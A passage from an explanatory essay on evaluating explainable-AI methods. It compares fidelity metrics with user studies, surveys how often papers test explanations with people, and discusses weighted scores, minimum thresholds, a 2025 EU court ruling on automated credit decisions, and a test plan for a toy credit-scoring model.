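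The fidelity scores don't fill this gap, because infidelity applies to the numbers that LIME and SHAP produced before the language model turned them into text. If the text had named the wrong symptom as the main reason, the infidelity score would have been the same. LIME scored better than SHAP on infidelity on both datasets, although the SHAP explanations got higher ratings.

Corrales plans to validate the simulated ratings with human participants. Repeating the same design with real doctors and patients would show whether they like the explanations. Testing whether tailoring the explanations to each group helps would also require some participants to rate an explanation written for a different group.

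## How the measures can be combined

Computed metrics can show that an explanation is wrong about the model, and performance tests can show that people don't understand it. Evaluators who want to check for both problems need both kinds of measure, and have to decide what to do when one result is good and the other is bad.

### What researchers measure in practice

Most papers on explainable AI report no test with people, but the exact share is uncertain. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject in Scopus, a database of research literature. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128 had done one, or 0.7% of the total.

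The true share is probably several times higher. An abstract passed the filter only if it had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "evaluation", "experiment" or "feedback". An abstract that mentioned only a "user study", "50 participants" or "we tested the explanations with loan officers" would fail. The researchers did not read the other 18,001 papers, but they calculated the 0.7% as if none of them had a human study.

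Other searches found many more studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 user studies in health care alone. It excluded 967 papers that had looked relevant from their titles and abstracts but were not about health care. Of the 274 health care papers that reached the same stage, 84 had no user study. If the proportion was similar in other fields, about 670 of the 967 papers include user studies, five times the number that Suh and colleagues found in all fields together.

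Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. They also cite a review by Meike Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five tested its method with users. Both figures support the conclusion that such tests are uncommon. Suh and colleagues also found that 109 of the 237 relevant papers that passed their filter had no human evaluation, a result that doesn't depend on how many papers the filter missed. Some of the 109 had only compared explanations with labels that people had supplied earlier.

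The health care review and two others counted what user studies measure. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) covered 97 papers from nine conferences. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) covered 77 studies from 73 papers and left out explanations of images.

| Number that measured | Rong and colleagues (97 papers) | Kim and colleagues (77 studies) | Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues (82 papers) |
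|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 31 | 46 | 30 |
| Understanding, rated or tested | 44 | 31 | 33 |
| Satisfaction | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| Performance on the task | 20 | 20 | 23 |

Kim and colleagues searched for words such as "trust" and "understandable", which probably raised their counts for those two measures.

Researchers seldom use several of these measures on the same explanations. Among the papers that Rong and colleagues list, 22 asked people how well they understood, 25 tested their understanding, and only nine did both. Three of the 31 papers that measured trust also tested understanding, as did one of the ten that measured satisfaction.

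Even fewer studies combine user measures with a measure of fidelity. Only one of the 82 health care studies measured whether the explanation was correct about the model. Some of the other teams may have checked this in earlier work, but readers can't assume so. Without this check, if doctors make worse decisions with an explanation, nobody can tell whether the explanation was wrong or just unclear.

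Even studies that measure the same quality are often hard to compare. Of the 73 papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed, only 19 used a questionnaire or other framework that another paper in the review also used.

### Three views of what should come first

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues for relying mainly on computed metrics, because researchers can design a user study that confirms what they hoped to find. People may also like an explanation whose logic differs from the model's, in which case their approval is not evidence that they understand the model. For legal, ethical and safety purposes, Rosenfeld would usually grade an explanation pass or fail, and one with low fidelity would fail.

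He proposes four metrics: the difference in performance between the model and the logic in the explanation, the number of rules, the number of features, and stability. Extra rules or features lower the performance score by a penalty:

penalty = λ × (size − c), or zero if size is no more than c

Here c is the size that people can manage without difficulty, and λ is the penalty for each rule or feature beyond c. Suppose one rule predicts repayment with 94% accuracy and a set of five rules does so with 95.5%. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, the set loses two points for its four extra rules, so the single rule scores higher, by 94 to 93.5. With c = 5 there is no penalty, and the set scores higher. Rosenfeld writes that his metrics can't suffer from confirmation bias, but a researcher who prefers one of these explanations could choose the value of c that favours it. He suggests using studies with people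 to set such values, so the computed score would partly depend on user measures.

The performance difference is also a poor measure of fidelity. Suppose the lender's model and a simpler one are each right about 90 of 100 applicants. The difference is zero, so Rosenfeld would treat the models as equivalent. But if they are wrong about different people, they disagree about 20 of the 100. An explanation based on the simpler model would give those 20 applicants reasons for a decision the lender did not make.

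*Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the user's experience. It adapts a framework for recommender systems, which suggest things like films. The adapted framework traces how properties of the model and the explanation affect what users perceive, and how this in turn affects their experience and behaviour. For example, a longer explanation may take more effort to read, which may make it harder to understand. Computed metrics and questionnaires both supply data, and a statistical method, structural equation modelling, estimates all the links together. An evaluator could then see which explanation works better and why.

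Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. Medical staff see a SHAP chart and decide whether to discharge the patient. The researchers start with five outcomes, such as trust and performance, and add 12 properties that should affect them. None of the 17 is whether the explanation describes the model correctly, although their own table suggests that this could increase trust. This is a serious omission, because a misleading chart could affect a decision to send someone home. The omission also shows a risk of choosing measures by their expected effect on users, who often can't tell that an explanation is wrong.

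The statistical analysis would be demanding too. Seventeen properties have 136 pairwise correlations, while the health care studies averaged 34.5 participants. In the example, the researchers would average each computed score over the explanations and give out questionnaires at the end. If all the staff saw the same charts, this average would be the same for everyone, so it couldn't help explain why their answers differed. The researchers would have to vary the quality of the explanations from person to person. The 2023 paper left testing the framework on users to future work.

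Sokol and Vogt propose testing each part of an explanation system separately, in the setting where people will use it, and then testing the parts together. In the toy credit model, the parts include the program that calculates 5, 3 and 1, the letter that presents those numbers, and the procedure for asking questions about the letter. The program needs mostly computed checks, while the letter and the procedure need tests with people. They attribute contradictory results in user studies partly to neglected differences in setting and procedure, and to the quality of the model. For example, loan officers might reject a good explanation because the model it describes is bad.

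This is the most useful of the three approaches for finding faults, because a failed check shows which part needs repair. Sokol and Vogt also hope to build a library of tested parts that developers can reuse. However, they seem too optimistic in suggesting that a new counterfactual method would need only computed checks because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly on people. Liedeker and colleagues found that the same metrics related to people's ratings differently for mushrooms and for obesity, so a type of explanation that works in one setting still needs to be tested in another.

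The three views overlap more than their different emphases suggest. Rosenfeld allows user studies alongside his metrics, and the framework by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues includes computed scores. The three views differ mainly on which bad result is enough to reject an explanation.

### Why a weighted score can reward a false explanation

The simplest way to combine measures is to put them on a common scale and average them:

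total = w × fidelity + (1 − w) × satisfaction

The weight w, from 0 to 1, is the importance of fidelity. Suppose the lender tests two refusal letters. Letter A gives the right reasons in a dry style, and letter B is friendly but gets the main reason wrong.

| | Fidelity | Satisfaction | Total with w = 0.5 | Total with w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Letter B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.68 |

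With equal weights, the lender would choose the letter that misinforms applicants. Letter A scores higher only if w is above about 0.53, and the data do not determine whether w should be 0.5 or 0.6.

With a larger weight on fidelity, it takes a larger gain in satisfaction to offset the same loss of fidelity, but the trade is still possible. Even with w = 0.8, a letter with fidelity of 0.8 and perfect satisfaction would score 0.84, compared with 0.82 for letter A. Multiplying the two numbers instead of averaging them doesn't prevent the trade either, since letter B still scores higher than letter A, by 0.475 to 0.45.

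Weighting the measures is more reasonable when people would accept the trade-off if they knew about it. An applicant might accept a slightly longer letter in return for clearer advice, but she would be unlikely to accept a false reason in return for a friendlier tone. She also can't notice this second trade-off, because she can't see the model.

### Separate requirements and the European court ruling

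The lender can avoid this problem by setting a minimum for each measure. If fidelity must be at least 0.8, letter B fails whatever its satisfaction score. It makes sense to check fidelity first, because the check is quick and there is no point in asking people to study a letter that the lender will have to correct.

European law gives another reason to treat accuracy and clarity as separate requirements. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator had turned down. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good. A clear letter about that score would therefore not have explained the refusal.

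The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". The description must be accurate, so a plausible account of how lenders usually decide would not be enough. It must also let the person understand which of her data the company used and how, so providing the algorithm alone is not enough. Neither quality makes up for a lack of the other, so a weighted average of the two would be a poor model of this duty.

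The ruling also affects who can check accuracy. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An applicant who can't inspect the model may therefore still benefit from an accuracy check by the authority or court.

The Court's summary sets no minimum fidelity score and mentions no comprehension test, so good results on both would not prove that a lender has complied. The standard also concerns the person who received the decision. A test in which 90% of readers understood a letter is useful evidence about the letter, but the applicant who received it may still not understand it.

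Any numerical minimum has weaknesses. There is little difference between fidelity of 0.79 and 0.80, and no experiment has established which value is enough. Results from people also vary by chance. Suppose the lender requires 80% of readers to pass a comprehension test and tests the letter on 50 people. If exactly 80% of all applicants would pass, the letter would fail the requirement about four times in ten. The lender should look at the range of plausible pass rates among all applicants and test more people when the result is close to 80%.

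### Reporting a profile or withholding bad explanations

A profile lists the results side by side without adding them up. Anyone comparing letters A and B could see that one is more accurate and the other more popular. An auditor and a designer could use the same table for different purposes. Profiles are the best format for publishing results, but the lender still needs a way to choose which letter to send. It should set its minimum requirements before it sees the results, as with the choice of a baseline, and publish the full profile afterwards.

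Another possibility is to train a program on people's judgements of past explanations and have it withhold new ones that people would probably judge poor. The program assesses each letter before the lender sends it, whereas the other approaches are ways to choose one method for everyone.

Its value depends on what people can judge. Suppose the lender produces 1,000 letters, of which 100 give the wrong main reason. Reviewers who can't see the model reject 200 letters that seem unreasonable to them, 30 of them false and 170 true. A program that learned to copy the reviewers perfectly would withhold the same 200. Of the 800 letters sent, 70 would be false, or 8.8% instead of 10%. This is a small improvement, and 170 applicants would lose an accurate explanation, perhaps because it revealed something odd about the model.

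Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, object more generally to evaluating explanations by plausibility, or how reasonable they look compared with a person's explanation. They argue that optimising for plausibility is sometimes harmful and never makes a model more understandable. In the toy model, a program that favoured plausible letters would hide the accurate ones that could have exposed the coding mistake.

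Withholding an explanation is safer when the reviewers judge something they can see, such as an undefined term or a missing contact address. The lender would also need a person to write a replacement, since an applicant who is entitled to an explanation must still receive one after a program rejects the first draft.

### A plan for the toy credit model

The lender wants to send refused applicants a letter and show its loan officers the reasons behind each score. It should first write down the purpose of each explanation. The letter should tell applicants why the lender refused them and what would have changed the result. The reasons shown to loan officers should help them notice when the model is wrong.

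In their 2025 review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues suggest listing the relevant properties, finding existing measures for them, and working out which ones need no users. A user may have only five minutes, too little for a 20-question survey, so researchers can reserve participants' time for the most important of the remaining measures.

**Fidelity.** The toy model has only eight possible kinds of applicant, and it refuses three of them. The lender can therefore check every statement a letter might make.

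| Refused applicant | Score now | With low debt | With over a year in the job | Without missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and new job | 6 | 6, refused | 5, approved | 1, approved |
| Missed payments and high debt | 8 | 5, approved | 8, refused | 3, approved |
| All three | 9 | 6, refused | 8, refused | 4, approved |

Suppose a draft explanation tells everyone with high debt that they would have got the loan with low debt. This is true for the applicant with 8 points but false for the one with 9. If most applicants with high debt are like the first, an average over all of them could hide the error, so the lender should also look at the worst results.

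A real model has too many possible inputs to check them all, so the lender would test a large sample of past refusals, using metrics that match the letter's claims. If the letter names a change that would have led to approval, a program can make that change and rerun the model. If the letter names the main reason for refusal, the lender needs a deletion-type test and has to state what it compares the applicant with. These checks should use the finished letter, because someone may make a mistake when turning the numbers into sentences.

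**The applicant's understanding.** The lender then recruits people like its applicants and gives them the letter for someone with all three marks. They can keep the letter while they answer, as a real applicant would. They have to say whether she would get the loan in three situations:

- She clears her debt and changes nothing else. (No)
- She clears her debt and completes a year in her job. (Yes)
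- She has no missed payments but still has the debt and the new job. (Yes)

Someone who guesses has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. Other groups should answer the same questions after reading a letter without reasons or a placebic letter, so that the lender can see what the real reasons add. If 60% of people pass with one letter and 80% with another, the study needs about 80 people per letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice the average size of the health care studies.

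If many people get the first question wrong, the lender could add a sentence saying that clearing the debt alone would not be enough. This is true for the applicant with 9 points but false for the one with 8, so the program must add the sentence only to letters where it is true. The lender therefore has to repeat the fidelity check after changing the letter, because the new sentence could make some letters inaccurate.

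**The officer's decisions.** Officers need a different test because their job is to judge the model's output, not predict it. Since nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, the lender could prepare files that its own policy clearly decides. In some, the applicant would have missed payments during a hospital stay, and the policy tells officers to disregard those. In others, the model's refusal would be correct.

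One group of officers would see only the score and another would also see the explanation. The lender should report separately how often each group accepts wrong refusals and how often it overturns correct ones, so that general suspicion of the model isn't mistaken for better judgement. Prepared files test whether officers can find a mistake, but officers may look harder during a test than on a busy day, so the lender should also review a sample of their real decisions.

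After the test, but before they learn their scores, people rate a few statements about specific needs. Applicants could rate "I know why the lender refused the application" and "I know how to challenge the decision". Officers could rate whether the screen shows what they need without slowing them down. A low rating on one of these statements would show the lender what to change, unlike a low satisfaction score.

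The overall pass rate can differ widely from the rates for particular groups. An 80% pass rate on the comprehension test could mean that 90% of fluent English speakers pass but only 40% of other readers do, if those other readers make up a fifth of the sample. In a sample of 80, they would number only 16, and their pass rate would be uncertain by about 24 percentage points either way. The lender should therefore recruit extra people from small groups that may have difficulty. In the health care review, 25 papers had participants with different levels of experience, but only five analysed whether those differences affected the results.

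The lender should try to improve the letter for everyone before writing separate versions. As the studies of personalisation showed, a group that does badly with one version doesn't necessarily need a separate one.

Each kind of failure calls for a different response:

| Result | What the lender should change |
|---|---|
| The letter is wrong about the model | The explanation method or the text, before any test with people |
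| The letter is right and exposes a fault, such as 5 points for a new job | The model |
| Readers can't say what would get her the loan, even if they like the letter | The information in the letter |
| Officers accept as many wrong refusals as they do with the score alone | The officers' screen or working procedure |
| Readers pass the test but feel they don't understand | The wording and layout, while keeping the same reasons |
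| One group does much worse | The letter for everyone, or for that group if a different version suits it best |

If officers accept just as many wrong refusals with the explanation as without it, the lender also shouldn't claim that their review protects applicants from the model's mistakes. It could ask officers to record any fact in the file that the model doesn't use, then repeat the test to see whether this helps.

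Once the letters are in use, the lender can track the people who apply again. If many of them cleared their debts but were refused again after moving to better-paid jobs, the letter also needs to say that a new job restarts the year.
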